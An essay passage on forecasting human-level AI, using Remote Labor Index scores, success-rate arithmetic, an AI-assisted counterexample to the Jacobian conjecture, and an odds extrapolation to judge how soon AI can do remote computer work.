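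The best available evidence on how well AI can do remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

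A score of 41.3% is well short of "virtually all" cognitive tasks. An employee also has to complete one project after another. If successes were independent, a system with this success rate would complete five projects in a row only about once in 83 attempts. Successes are probably not independent, so the system may be dependable at some kinds of work and nearly useless at others. In that case, it could replace some freelancers entirely without being a human-level AI.

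The index also covers only part of the 2011 definition. A finished freelance project is weak evidence of the social skill needed to calm an angry customer or manage a team, and few clients hire a freelancer to make a scientific discovery. AI is further ahead in scientific creativity than the index suggests. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) describes how a counterexample found with an Anthropic model disproved a long-standing conjecture in algebra. One respondent to the 2011 poll wrote that human-level AI would follow within five years of "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". Systems that can solve problems like the Jacobian conjecture but fail at most freelance projects are above human level at some tasks and below it at many others.

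The gap could close quickly. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, which means the odds of success rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10. Another 27-fold rise at the same pace would bring the success rate to 95%, or odds of about 19:1, around the end of 2027. This calculation uses only two points, and the remaining projects may be much harder than those AI can already do. It still gives some reason to think the median forecast of November 2030 may be too late, at least for work that people do at a computer.

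If the leading laboratories pass such a test within weeks of each other, their public release dates will not show which was first, because each has stronger unreleased models. Outside testers would need access to those models and to records of when training finished. They could work out the order afterwards if the companies had kept copies and let them run the same test on each.
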